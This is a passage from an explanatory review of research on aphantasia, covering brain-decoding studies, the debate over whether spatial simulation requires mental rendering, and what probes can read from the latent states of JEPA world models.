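The third requirement also has a weakness. If close resemblance to the brain activity produced by seeing is what makes a mental image conscious, every unconscious image would fail the requirement, and Scholz and colleagues would have ruled out unconscious imagery by definition. To avoid this, they would need an independent reason to think that an image can resemble seeing and remain unconscious.

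Pearson's view instead assumes that the signal in V1 is "pictorial", as he told Live Science for *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring*. But V1 also responds to where people direct their attention, so information there isn't necessarily pictorial.

### What a failed transfer means

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why cross-decoding can fail. In it, V1 has only three voxels. Voxels A and B are in the hemisphere that responds to a real patch, and voxel C is in the other.

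| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone sees vertical stripes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anyone sees horizontal stripes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Typical imager imagines vertical stripes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical imager imagines horizontal stripes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Person with aphantasia tries to imagine vertical stripes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person with aphantasia tries to imagine horizontal stripes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decoder trained on seeing would output "vertical" whenever A is higher than B. It would also work when a typical imager imagines the stripes, because the same voxels change in the same direction, but by a smaller amount. In the person with aphantasia, A and B are always equal, so the decoder would perform at chance. A new decoder trained on this person's attempts at imagining would succeed by using C.

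Cross-decoding tests whether the same voxels carry the information in the same way. It can't show what C represents, which might be a picture in an unusual place, a line without stripes or the after-effect of a word. One could investigate this by training a decoder on patches people see on the left and testing it on patches they try to imagine on the right. In people with aphantasia, both should involve the right side of the brain. If the decoder succeeded, their attempts to imagine would resemble seeing after all, but on the wrong side of the brain.

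A failed transfer can also be a false negative. *Reliable and predictive non-perceptual representations in primary visual cortex* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier abstract by the same team, reports that the transfer was significant in typical imagers but failed in aphantasia. With only 14 people in the aphantasia group, that contrast alone does not show that the groups differ. Real patches also produced a weaker response in the aphantasia group's V1, which could have made a shared pattern harder to detect.

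### Remembering a line instead of a picture

A successful transfer does not prove there is a picture either, as researchers at New York University showed with 16 healthy volunteers not selected for strong or weak imagery. The volunteers remembered the angle of a striped disc for 12 seconds. The researchers had divided the disc into rings or wedges and swapped the light and dark stripes in alternate pieces.

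The angle of the stripes was the same in both versions, but the edges between the pieces changed how early visual cortex responded. Vertical stripes divided into rings produced the strongest response above and below the centre of gaze, while the same stripes divided into wedges produced it to the left and right. As a result, a decoder trained on responses to one version could not read the angle from responses to the other.

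During the delay, the two versions of the disc no longer produced different patterns, and a decoder trained on memories of one version could read memories of the other. This suggests that people did not remember the disc by keeping a copy of what they had seen. The researchers then used each voxel's preferred position in the visual field to map the activity, and found a single line at the angle of the stripes, whichever version people had seen. Participants seem to have kept only the angle and dropped the rings and wedges.

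The researchers also trained decoders on seeing and tested them on memory. In early visual cortex, a decoder trained on the rings could read memories of both versions, but one trained on the wedges could not. The rings worked because they happened to produce activity along the same line that people kept in memory. If the researchers had used only the rings, they could easily have concluded that people were storing a picture of the disc.

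For typical imagers in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, seeing and imagining may also have had only a line in common, rather than a complete picture. If so, the failure in aphantasia would mean that aphantasic participants' attempts to imagine didn't produce even a line in the usual place.

It is debatable whether such a line is a simple picture. It lies across the brain's map of the visual field and keeps the angle of the original, but not the width of the stripes, their contrast or the edges between the pieces. This makes it closer to spatial imagery than to object imagery. Nobody has established that people with aphantasia remember angles in this way, but doing so would explain how early visual cortex could help them without containing a picture.

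### Conflicting results

Other researchers have found quite different patterns in aphantasia. Nadine Dijkstra, a neuroscientist not involved in the study by Chang and colleagues, told Live Science that the study was small and "slightly contradictory" to other work.

The clearest contradiction comes from a conference abstract, *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025). Horikawa scanned people with aphantasia while they looked at pictures of objects and while they tried to imagine objects. Decoders were trained on brain activity during seeing to predict the features that an image-recognition network extracted from the pictures at several levels of detail. When people tried to imagine an object, the same decoders identified what kind of object it was more often than chance, and did so almost as well in people with aphantasia as in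 typical imagers.

If this result holds up, at least some brain activity in aphantasia meets Scholz and colleagues' third requirement. But Horikawa used whole objects and decoded activity from several visual areas, whereas Chang and colleagues used stripes and decoded activity from V1. Horikawa also compared the decoded descriptions with averages for each category of object. The decoders may therefore have detected the thought of a leopard, for example, but not a particular picture of one. People with aphantasia know what leopards look like, and that knowledge may activate some of the same areas as seeing one.

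*Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024) conflicts with Chang and colleagues' findings on deliberate attempts to imagine. Blindfolded participants heard evocative sounds and sometimes just listened, sometimes tried to picture what they heard. When people with aphantasia tried to form an image, the researchers could not decode the content of the sound from V1. When the same people just listened, the decoder succeeded, although they reported no images in either case.

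The sound experiment is good evidence that information can be present in V1 without the person experiencing imagery. It is weaker evidence of an unconscious picture, because a sound could affect V1 through its meaning alone.

#### Two studies from 2026

In the conference abstract *Aphantasia*, Hong and Yoon (2026) report scanning four people, three of whom had aphantasia, over four sessions. From activity in early visual cortex, the researchers could distinguish the angles of stripes that participants saw, remembered for 11 seconds or imagined. Hong and Yoon suggest that aphantasia may affect the experience of an image and not the information behind it.

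With so few participants, the study can show only that the information is present in some people with aphantasia. One comparison participant is too few to judge whether the signal is weaker than usual. Hong and Yoon call the information "sensory-like", but decoding each condition doesn't show that the conditions share a format. In the imagery condition, double-headed arrows showed participants which angle to imagine, and an arrow is itself a line at that angle. Unless the analysis excluded the brain's response to the arrow, the decoder could have read the angle from that response.

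The preprint *A cortical hierarchical mechanism for subjective visual experience during working memory* (Wu and Yu, 2026) found weaker signals in aphantasia. A related conference abstract, *Feedback to early visual cortex is required for conscious visual experience* (Wu and Yu, 2026), describes the task. Participants saw or imagined a striped patch moving on the right side of their visual field, then remembered its path. In a third condition, the path they remembered came from an illusion.

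Early visual cortex responded normally in people with aphantasia while the patch was on the screen. But during the delay, the path was harder to decode than in typical imagers in every condition. Activity in early visual cortex was also less closely linked to activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a region higher up towards the back of the head. The intraparietal sulcus on the right side of the brain, where a patch on the right would not normally register, held a non-visual record of the path. Wu and Yu think this record allows people with aphantasia to do the task.

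These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Hong and Yoon, because a weaker signal can still be strong enough to decode. They are harder to reconcile with those of Weber and colleagues, who found no sign of a weaker signal in people with weak imagery. Few of those participants had aphantasia, which may explain the difference. The tasks also differed, and remembering the path of a moving patch off to one side may require more from early visual cortex than remembering one angle in the centre.

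Wu and Yu conclude that signals from the intraparietal sulcus to early visual cortex are necessary for a conscious image. Their data show that the signals and the experience are both reduced in aphantasia, but not that one causes the other.

### Links to frontal and parietal areas

Another possibility is that the visual areas work normally in aphantasia but communicate less with the rest of the brain. *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used an especially powerful scanner to compare ten typical imagers with ten people with aphantasia who all had the minimum VVIQ score. Participants did a longer version of the task from Liu and Bartolomeo's earlier experiment, in which they tried to picture pairs of things and compare them, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer.

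The two groups were about equally accurate. People with aphantasia took 0.21 seconds longer on the imagery questions, but they also took 0.43 seconds longer when the pictures were in front of them. A lack of mental images therefore can't be the only reason they were slower.

People with aphantasia and typical imagers activated similar visual areas, including a region on the underside of the left temporal lobe that Liu and colleagues call the fusiform imagery node. In typical imagers, this region was active whatever they were imagining. In people with aphantasia, it had weaker functional connectivity with frontal and parietal areas, which are involved in attention and control. This means that its activity rose and fell less closely with activity in those areas.

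Liu and colleagues propose that we experience an image only when visual areas work together with these frontal and parietal areas. On this view, people with aphantasia can answer questions about a beaver because they have the information, but it doesn't become conscious, so they don't see the beaver.

The weaker link could also result from a different mental strategy. Eight of the ten people with aphantasia said they tend to divide pictures into parts and label them, then recall the labels when asked to visualise. Using a list of labels may require less coordination between visual and frontal areas. Functional connectivity can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show which region influences the other or what passes between them.

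The visual areas may not work entirely normally either. In the 2026 talk, Liu reports that activity patterns in the fusiform imagery node overlapped between seeing and imagining in typical imagers but not in people with aphantasia. This matches what Chang and colleagues found in V1, and suggests that in aphantasia the information differs in its format as well as in its links to other areas.

### What decoding can establish

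A decoder that beats chance on new data shows that information is present, provided that researchers have ruled out eye movements and leftover responses to the cue. To show that imagining shares a format with seeing, they also need a decoder trained on one to work on the other. They still need a comparison like the rings and wedges, because a decoder can transfer when the only thing in common is a line.

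Decoding can't show that people use the information. To test whether they do, researchers could disrupt early visual cortex during the delay, for instance with a magnetic pulse to the scalp, and see whether people with aphantasia remember angles less accurately. If they did no worse, the information in early visual cortex would probably be a by-product of some other process they use to remember the angles.

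Decoding accuracy also does not reveal whether someone experiences an image. Chang and colleagues decoded attempted images equally well from people who had mental pictures and people who reported almost none. Cross-decoding separated the two groups in their experiment, but it worked in both groups in Horikawa's.

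## Can a mind or machine simulate space without rendering it?

A computer can simulate space without rendering it as an image. In a video game, a ball that rolls behind a wall can keep moving while it is hidden from view. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) argues that the human mind has a similar split, and that people with aphantasia can simulate a scene but not render it. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) also considers people with aphantasia but argues nearly the opposite, that spatial reasoning depends on "fine-grained perceptual content" and that AI researchers should build world models that keep it.

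Neither side thinks that people perform mental rotation by using the picture they experience. They disagree about what underlies that picture.

### Physics and graphics

The comparison with video games goes back to *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017), which suggested that people predict how objects will move with something like a game engine, the software that runs the world inside a game. A game engine stores two descriptions of each object: a "body", which contains its position, mass, friction and rough outline, and a "shape", which contains the detailed surface that the player will see. When two rubber ducks collide, the engine only has to check whether their bodies overlap, so it may treat each duck as a plain box and use details such as the beak only for drawing.

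If people use shortcuts like those in game engines, they should make similar mistakes. A roly-poly toy springs back up when someone tips it over, because most of its weight is at the bottom, but people expect it to stay down. Ullman and colleagues point out that a game engine would make the same wrong prediction if it replaced the toy with a simple solid of even density.

### A falling block

Suppose a red wooden block slips off a shelf, with its underside 1.25 metres above the floor. To simulate the fall, a program needs the block's height, speed and size. Gravity adds about 10 metres per second to the speed every second, so for each step of 0.1 seconds:

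new speed = old speed + 10 × 0.1

new height = old height − average speed during the step × 0.1

| Time (seconds) | Speed (metres per second) | Height (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.00 |

The block lands after half a second. The program can use the same numbers to answer other questions. For example, a ball one metre from the landing spot, rolling towards it at 2 metres per second, will arrive when the block does.

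Rendering turns these numbers into an image. The program also needs the colour of the block, the grain of the wood, the position of the lamp and the viewpoint. If the lamp is overhead, the program has to draw a shadow that shrinks as the block comes down. Even a small image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers (three per pixel), whereas only two numbers in the simulation change as the block falls.

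The renderer uses the block's height to draw the image, but calculating the height doesn't require the image. Painting the block blue would change every frame but not the table. If the renderer stopped working, the block would still land after half a second.

Game engines keep physics apart from graphics, but many AI world models are not designed to. Ullman and colleagues contrast game engines with neural networks that hold a whole scene in one long vector and predict the next vector from it, as a JEPA does. Researchers have to test whether a particular network separates physics from graphics.

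### Aphantasia as broken rendering

In *Imagination* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview, Ullman compares aphantasia to a broken renderer: the mind still builds the scene, but "the last-mile rendering isn't happening". When asked how many windows their home has, many people feel as if they are moving a camera around the house and counting. People with aphantasia pause, count and report seeing nothing. Ullman concludes that typical imagers are fooling themselves about what their mental pictures do, because they actually rely on an underlying non-visual framework.

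Ullman also thinks that typical imagers render much less than they suppose. Someone who imagines a person knocking a ball off a table may not give the ball a colour until somebody asks. Programmers call this approach lazy evaluation, where the computer puts off a calculation until something needs the result.

The evidence from aphantasia doesn't show that mental pictures play no role in spatial reasoning. If some people can count windows without a mental picture, then a picture isn't necessary for the task. But typical imagers may still use theirs, just as a person who does sums on paper uses the paper, even though others can do the same sums in their heads.

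Balaban and Ullman connect the split to two pathways in the brain. The dorsal stream runs from the visual cortex up to the parietal lobe and is associated with location and action. The ventral stream runs down into the temporal lobe and is associated with recognising things.

Recent recordings give some support to the simulation half of this proposal. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod et al., 2026) reports recordings from two people with paralysis who had electrodes in the superior parietal lobule, part of the dorsal stream. They watched videos of block towers and judged either which way the tower would fall or whether more of its blocks were blue or yellow. In the one participant whose neurons could be recorded individually, firing rose by 2.67 spikes per second during judgements about falling and by 1.53 during judgements about colour.

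A decoder could also predict from these neurons whether a moving object would hit another, starting about 0.6 seconds before contact. When trained on rolling objects, it also worked on thrown ones, but only from about 0.3 seconds before contact. The neurons therefore seem to represent the coming collision and not just the look of one kind of video.

However, 42% of the recorded units responded during the colour task and 58% during the physics task, so the area does not deal only with physics. The participants were also watching videos rather than imagining anything, so the experiment can't show what the brain does without a picture.

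Other findings fit the two pathways less neatly. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (2026), SP Arun reports that neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex begin to encode objects' mass after the animals have handled them. This area belongs to the ventral stream, which should handle graphics if the split followed the anatomy closely. In another abstract, RT Pramod reports that the brain's network for physical reasoning also responds to sounds and language, which suggests that at least part of the simulation isn't tied to sight.

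### What is rendering for?

If simulation can do so much, it is unclear why people have mental images at all. Balaban and Ullman themselves ask why the mind would spend energy "putting paint on a canvas that does not matter".

In a February 2026 letter, *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, Zeman, Digard and colleagues doubt that a process as elaborate as forming mental images serves no purpose, although they think it probably takes the brain less effort than it might take an artificial model. They propose that its main function is social. The most consistent cognitive difference they find between people with and without imagery is in memory for their own lives. Many people with aphantasia know the facts of important events but can't relive them. They suggest that reliving the past helps people maintain a sense of who they are and share memories with others.

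Zeman and colleagues also cite evidence that people with aphantasia become less absorbed in fiction, feel less empathy when they hear someone's misfortune described, and take longer to recognise emotions in others. Aphantasia is associated with autism and with difficulty identifying one's own feelings.

These are correlations, and some may have other causes. If autism is more common among people with aphantasia, for instance, it could account for part of the social difference. The finding on verbal descriptions is more specific to imagery, because a listener who pictures a friend falling down the stairs has a mental image that a listener with aphantasia lacks. Zeman and colleagues do not claim that imagery is necessary or sufficient for empathy, and they note that many people with aphantasia are artists.

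Mental images may also have no function of their own. They might be a side effect of having a visual system. Zeman and colleagues mention this possibility but think a social function deserves further study.

In their reply, *Emotion may indirectly link rendering and social reasoning* (2026), Balaban and Ullman allow that rendering may be connected to social reasoning indirectly, through emotion. Suppose picturing the friend's fall makes the listener wince, and the wince prompts sympathy. The picture would then affect how the listener treats the friend, even if the listener worked out what the friend was thinking without it.

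The social proposal is compatible with the broken-rendering account of spatial tasks, because rendering could matter a great deal in conversation but contribute nothing to mentally rotating a block. Zeman and colleagues accept that intact "physical imagery" could explain why people with aphantasia do well on spatial tasks.

### The case for fine-grained perceptual content

Luo and colleagues are concerned with how researchers test AI systems for spatial world models. Many of the tests, such as mental rotation, come from psychology, and researchers use them because they assume that people solve them by simulation. Luo and colleagues think this assumption rests on a mistaken picture of how people simulate. Their argument has four steps:

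1. The dorsal and ventral streams exchange information constantly, so the anatomy gives no reason to treat simulation and rendering as separate systems.
2. Dorsal areas contribute to conscious vision. Some of them track where things are relative to the head and body, which keeps the visible world stable when the eyes move. Researchers have also decoded the identity of objects from posterior parietal cortex.
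3. Conscious vision depends on "higher-order" representations in frontal and parietal areas. These describe how perceptual states relate to one another, including the distances between objects.
4. Higher-order representations contain fine-grained geometry but are not conscious in themselves. The brain can therefore use them to reason about space whether or not an experience follows.

The third step comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, which remain controversial. In the version that Luo and colleagues describe most fully, a mechanism in the brain classifies a signal as reflecting the outside world, imagination or noise. They compare it to the discriminator, the part of a generative adversarial network that learns to tell real images from artificial ones. When a signal passes, the mechanism sends a pointer back to the visual areas that hold the details. Those areas decode the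 details, and this decoding is the rendering that produces an experience.

On this account, aphantasia could arise because the mechanism fails to pass the signal or because the visual areas fail to decode it. Luo and colleagues think a decoding failure is the more likely cause. They reason that people must judge how reliable their information is to make decisions, and people with aphantasia do this well on spatial tasks. They also cite a study of 12 people who lost their imagery through brain damage. In all 12, the damage affected regions functionally connected to the left fusiform gyrus, in the ventral stream, and the study found no significant damage in prefrontal cortex. Luo and colleagues conclude that the fine-grained representation survives in aphantasia and explains the good performance.

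The lesion study only weakly supports this conclusion. It helps locate the damage that stops people from having mental images, but it doesn't show what information those people still have or whether they use it. Its findings may also not apply to people who have never had imagery.

The gap between the second step and the conclusion is larger. Even if dorsal areas do supply spatial information to conscious vision, that is what Balaban and Ullman would expect, since a game's renderer also takes the block's position from the physics engine. Evidence against their view would have to show information flowing the other way, with the block's appearance affecting the simulation of its fall. Decoding an object's identity from parietal cortex comes closer, but it shows only that the information is present there.

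Luo and colleagues also grant that rendering, in the sense of decoding, "may not directly contribute to spatial reasoning". But they reject the idea that an abstract, schematic description of the scene could be enough for such reasoning.

#### Evidence from robots

Luo and colleagues cite robotics as support. Engineers often train robots in a physics engine such as MuJoCo, which simulates the robot and its surroundings, but controllers that rely on the engine alone tend to work badly in the real world. Robots do much better with vision encoders trained on large collections of images and video. VIP, for example, turns camera images into vectors and uses them to calculate the reward that guides the robot's learning. R3M provides a general-purpose visual representation for handling objects.

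These successes show that robots need good vision, but not that they need a detailed picture to plan with. A robot with a camera has to work out where the block is before it can predict where the block will go. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the equivalent step in people "derendering", in which the mind turns an image into an abstract description of objects in space. A better encoder would help with derendering even if the planning that followed used only positions and speeds. VIP and R3M also produce vectors, not images.

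The weaknesses that Luo and colleagues list for physics engines have little to do with appearance either. They include mismatches between the simulation and reality, parts of the scene that the robot can't observe, and the heavy computation needed when objects touch. Rendering a block's wood grain, for example, wouldn't correct a wrong value for its friction.

Video generators are more relevant because they do render. Luo and colleagues point to Veo 3, which attempts mazes and Sudoku by generating successive video frames. They hypothesise that this "chain of frames" could let machines reason about space step by step, as people do when they visualise a sequence of events. This is evidence that a system can solve spatial problems by rendering, but it doesn't show that rendering is necessary.

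Luo and colleagues also cite language models' poor results on mental rotation and similar tasks, though the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. They claim that the human brain is a sensible guide because it is the only system known to have these abilities, but they do not claim that machines must work as people do.

### Picture-like or just precise?

Part of the dispute comes from the word "perceptual". A record of a falling block's wood grain is picture-like, while a record that the block is 1.253 metres above the floor is fine-grained but not picture-like. Luo and colleagues mostly describe the needs of spatial reasoning in terms of geometry, such as distances and the relations between objects. Balaban and Ullman say that the simulation already includes geometry and can hold facts such as colour in abstract form, much as an engineer could write "red" on a plan.

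They still disagree about how precise the geometry has to be. Luo and colleagues doubt that coarse approximations are enough. *Human-Like Coarse Object Representations in Vision Models* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people predict motion using rough solid bodies that smooth over an object's hollows. Infants seem to track objects in a similar way. When a toy duck goes behind a screen and a toy truck comes out, babies under a year old are not surprised to find only one object there, perhaps because the two toys have similar rough bodies.

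Some tasks, however, need more than a rough body. In Shepard and Metzler's rotation task, an object and its mirror image fit into the same box, so anyone who represented them as boxes could not tell them apart. They would need to know how the ten cubes in each object are arranged, which could be recorded as three coordinates per cube, or 30 numbers per object. That is more detail than a box provides, as Luo and colleagues would expect, but far less than a picture, and it includes nothing about colour, texture or light.

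### What slower answers mean

A game's physics engine doesn't slow down if its renderer fails. The simplest version of the broken-rendering account therefore predicts that people with aphantasia will mentally rotate objects as quickly as anyone else. In the largest studies they have often been slower, though Paul and colleagues found no difference in speed.

Kay and colleagues found that people with aphantasia were slower and more accurate than others, and linked this to their use of different strategies. Yet Luo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the two groups perform comparably. Balaban and Ullman take the success of people with aphantasia as evidence of intact simulation, while Luo and colleagues take it as evidence of fine-grained perceptual content. Both sides assume that people with aphantasia do what everyone else does, but without the mental picture. If they mostly apply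 rules instead, their success supports neither conclusion.

Slower answers don't prove the process is different. People with aphantasia may be more careful, and Liu and colleagues found them slower even when the pictures were in view. Alternatively, typical imagers may simulate in the same way but use an image to check the result, in which case rendering would be helpful but not necessary.

### Does following a rule count as spatial reasoning?

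People don't need to simulate everything. Ullman and colleagues accept that some physical problems can be solved by quick qualitative reasoning, and a rival school holds that intuitive physics depends mainly on simple perceptual rules. Anyone who knows that unsupported things fall can predict that the block will reach the floor, without having to calculate its height at any moment.

In *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, Scholz (2024) warns against assuming that people must use mental images to succeed at imagery tasks. Success does not prove that they used simulation either, since people with aphantasia may answer some questions from factual knowledge. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* does not rule this out.

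If any reliable method of answering spatial questions counts as spatial reasoning, aphantasia is good evidence that spatial reasoning doesn't require experiencing mental images. Luo and colleagues define a spatial world model more narrowly, as a representation that supports flexible reasoning about spatial relations, and a rule that works for only one kind of question would not qualify.

New questions can help distinguish working through a layout from remembering an answer. For example, we could ask someone who has just counted the windows in their house which one is directly above the front door. They could probably answer if they had worked through the layout, but not if they had only remembered the total. Likewise, a program that tracks a falling block's height and speed can predict whether it will hit the ball, but a program that has only the rule that blocks fall cannot.

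## What can probes read from world models that never draw pictures?

Probes can usually recover objects' positions from a JEPA's latent states, even though training never required the model to draw them. They recover orientation less reliably, and how well they recover properties such as speed and stiffness depends heavily on what the model had to predict. It is largely unknown whether the latent states retain colour and texture, because researchers have rarely looked for them.

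### How a JEPA learns and plans

A program can easily simulate a falling block if a person has already chosen the right variables, such as height and speed. A JEPA starts with only camera frames and actions, so training has to produce the variables. LeWorldModel, built by Maes and colleagues, is a fairly simple JEPA. In one of its tasks, Push-T, a blue dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and the model learns from 20,000 recorded episodes. The encoder compresses each 224-by-224-pixel frame into a latent state, and the predictor uses recent states and actions to estimate the next one. One term in the training loss brings that estimate closer to the encoded next frame, and a second keeps the states spread out.

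To plan, the model needs a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The planner then samples 300 random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates where each would lead in five steps. Each sequence receives a cost:

cost = ‖predicted final state − goal state‖²

The planner keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences, samples 300 new ones similar to them, and repeats this up to 30 times. It can therefore compare 9,000 sequences and predict 45,000 states in one round of planning, without drawing any of them. It then carries out the best plan, receives the new frame and starts again. LeWorldModel reached the goal in 96% of Push-T trials, though the goals were fairly close, each taken from a frame 25 time steps later in a recorded episode.

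The goal doesn't have to be a picture either. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) trains a JEPA to turn a written instruction into a series of latent states, which the planner uses as targets. During planning, the only images the system needs are the camera's views of the current scene.

### Why appearance may survive training

Suppose an encoder describes a block with two numbers, one for its position and one for its colour. A push moves the block from position 2 to position 3 and leaves its colour (1, for red) unchanged, so the latent state goes from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The predictor adds 1 to the position and copies the colour, so its error is zero. If the encoder had left out the colour, the state would have gone from 2 to 3, and the error would also be zero. The latent prediction error therefore doesn't determine whether the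 encoder keeps the colour.

Pixel reconstruction error would differ between the two encoders. If some blocks are red and others blue, a decoder that receives only the position can't reliably reproduce the colour, so its error goes up.

Latent prediction tends to remove details that change unpredictably, like the flickering of leaves, because the predictor will get them wrong if the encoder records them. Stable details don't cause these errors. LeWorldModel's second training term may even favour them, because it rewards latent states that vary, and a colour that differs between episodes but stays the same within each one is an easy source of variation. Maes and colleagues found some sign of this. Early in training, pictures decoded from the latent states mostly showed slow features, which change little over time.

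The researchers also tested how LeWorldModel reacts to sudden changes. In some recordings an object jumped to a random place, and in others it changed colour. They measured "surprise", the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one that followed. Jumps increased surprise significantly in all three environments tested. Colour changes had a weaker effect that was not significant.

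PLDM, an earlier JEPA with more terms in its training objective, reacted significantly to both kinds of change in two of the three environments. Both models learn by predicting latent states, so this training method alone doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to colour.

These results are only indirect evidence about what the latent states contain. LeWorldModel may still store colour even though its reaction was not significant. PLDM's reaction doesn't prove that it stores colour, because an unfamiliar colour might cause the encoder to encode the object's position incorrectly.

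### Reading positions and angles

Maes and colleagues tested what LeWorldModel's latent states contain on Push-T by fitting a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. Each probe estimated the position of the dot (the "agent"), the position of the block or the block's angle from a single latent state. The researchers did the same for PLDM and for DINO-WM, which predicts the latent states of a frozen encoder already trained on about 124 million images.

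The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true values, with the linear probe first and the nonlinear probe second.

| | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

The nonlinear probe recovered all three quantities almost perfectly from every model. The linear probe did nearly as well on position but clearly worse on angle, especially with PLDM.

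A high correlation shows that a model contains the information being probed, but not that the probe's estimates are accurate, because correlation is unaffected by errors that shift or stretch all the estimates in the same way. The linear probe for agent position in DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.977 but an average squared error of 1.888. Judging by the other figures, the researchers seem to have scaled each quantity to a variance of 1. If so, always guessing the average position would have given an error of about 1, which is lower than the probe's, even though the probe's estimates rose and fell with the true position.

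LeWorldModel did much worse on orientation in OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The correlation between the linear probe's estimates and the cube's actual position was 0.997. For the cube's yaw (how far it has turned about the vertical axis), the correlation was 0.062 with the linear probe and 0.164 with the nonlinear one.

The images seem to reveal the cube's yaw, even though a cube can look the same after a quarter turn. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained PLDM on the same task, and their nonlinear probe read the yaw with a correlation of 0.904. LeWorldModel therefore seems either to drop the yaw or to store it in a form that neither probe could read.

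This comparison also shows how much results can vary between papers for nominally the same model. In the tests by Maes and colleagues, the nonlinear probe's correlation for yaw in PLDM was only 0.106. On Push-T, the linear probe's correlation for LeWorldModel's block angle was 0.902 in their paper and 0.998 in the one by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 50 passes through the data and Maes and colleagues for ten, which may explain part of the difference. Scores from different papers therefore can't be used to rank the models.

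### When a linear probe misses an angle

*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) changes the regularizer that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out. LeWorldModel applies it to all 192 numbers in the latent state together. On Push-T, Sub-JEPA applies it separately to 16 random projections of that state, each with 12 numbers.

Probes read positions slightly better from Sub-JEPA than from LeWorldModel. For the block's angle, the linear probe did slightly worse on Sub-JEPA (a correlation of 0.884 against 0.902), while the nonlinear probe did about equally well on both (0.990 against 0.989). Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that Sub-JEPA's separate projections may break up the angle, making it harder for a linear probe to recover. In both models, the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is much larger than the gap between the models.

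A simple example shows how a latent state can contain an angle exactly while a linear probe reads it badly. Suppose two of its numbers are the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For the four angles below, the best a linear probe can do is:

estimate = 135° − 90° × cosine − 90° × sine

| True angle | Cosine | Sine | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 45° |
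| 90° | 0 | 1 | 45° |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 225° |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 225° |

Every estimate is wrong by 45°, and the probe gives the same answer for 0° as for 90°. Even so, it scores fairly well:

R² = 1 − (4 × 45²) ÷ (135² + 45² + 45² + 135²) = 0.8

The correlation is the square root of this, about 0.89. (It is a coincidence that this is close to the published values. With angles spread evenly around the whole circle, the correlation would be 0.78.)

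A nonlinear probe can recover the angle perfectly, because each pair of sine and cosine values belongs to only one angle. The function atan2(sine, cosine) computes that angle, and a small network can learn to approximate it.

The linear probe fails because the researcher has written the orientation in degrees. Orientations of 359° and 1° are close together on the circle, but the numbers 359 and 1 are at opposite ends of the scale. If the probe had to output the cosine and sine instead, it could copy them without error. Neither Maes and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues say how they expressed the angle, so this may not be what happened in their models. But the possibility makes a poor linear score weak evidence that orientation is missing.

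### Positions and changes of position

Zhang and colleagues designed Delta-JEPA for planning, which requires information about how the scene will change as well as how it looks now. During training, a second network receives only the difference between two latent states and must predict which actions came between them. If the two states were identical, the difference would be zero and the network couldn't recover the actions. This prevents the latent states from all becoming the same, so Delta-JEPA doesn't need the loss term that keeps LeWorldModel's states spread out.

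The researchers tested the model on Two-Room, in which a red dot has to go through a door to reach a target in the next room. One set of probes estimated the dot's position from a latent state. Another estimated how far and in what direction the dot had moved, using the difference between consecutive latent states. Each test used 20,000 examples, split by episode. The table gives the correlations.

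| | Position, linear | Position, nonlinear | Change, linear | Change, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.813 | 0.955 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 0.997 | 0.674 | 0.928 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.958 |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.997 |

A nonlinear probe could locate the dot almost perfectly in all four models. Changes in the dot's position were harder to read, except in Delta-JEPA. One reason is that the steps are small. If a room is 200 units wide and the dot moves 2 units at a time, an estimate that is typically off by 3 units still locates the dot well but gives little information about which way it just moved.

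Delta-JEPA's advantage comes partly from the task. In Two-Room the action largely determines how the dot moves, so a latent difference that reveals the action will also reveal the change of position. Push-T is a better test, because the action moves the dot directly but moves the block only when the two touch. There, a linear probe read changes in the dot's position better from Delta-JEPA than from LeWorldModel (0.995 against 0.954). It read changes in the block worse, both for position (0.927 against 0.966) and for angle (0.924 against 0.959). Training the model to recover actions seems to have made the direct effects of actions easier to read and the rest of the scene somewhat harder to read.

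### Turning a latent state back into a picture

Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to draw scenes from LeWorldModel's latent states. It has to turn 192 numbers into 150,528, three for each pixel. The decoder divides the picture into 196 square patches and has a learned starting vector for each one, which is the same for every frame. The latent state modifies these vectors, and the decoder converts the results into pixels. The starting vectors can therefore store anything that never changes, such as the floor or the shape of the robot arm.

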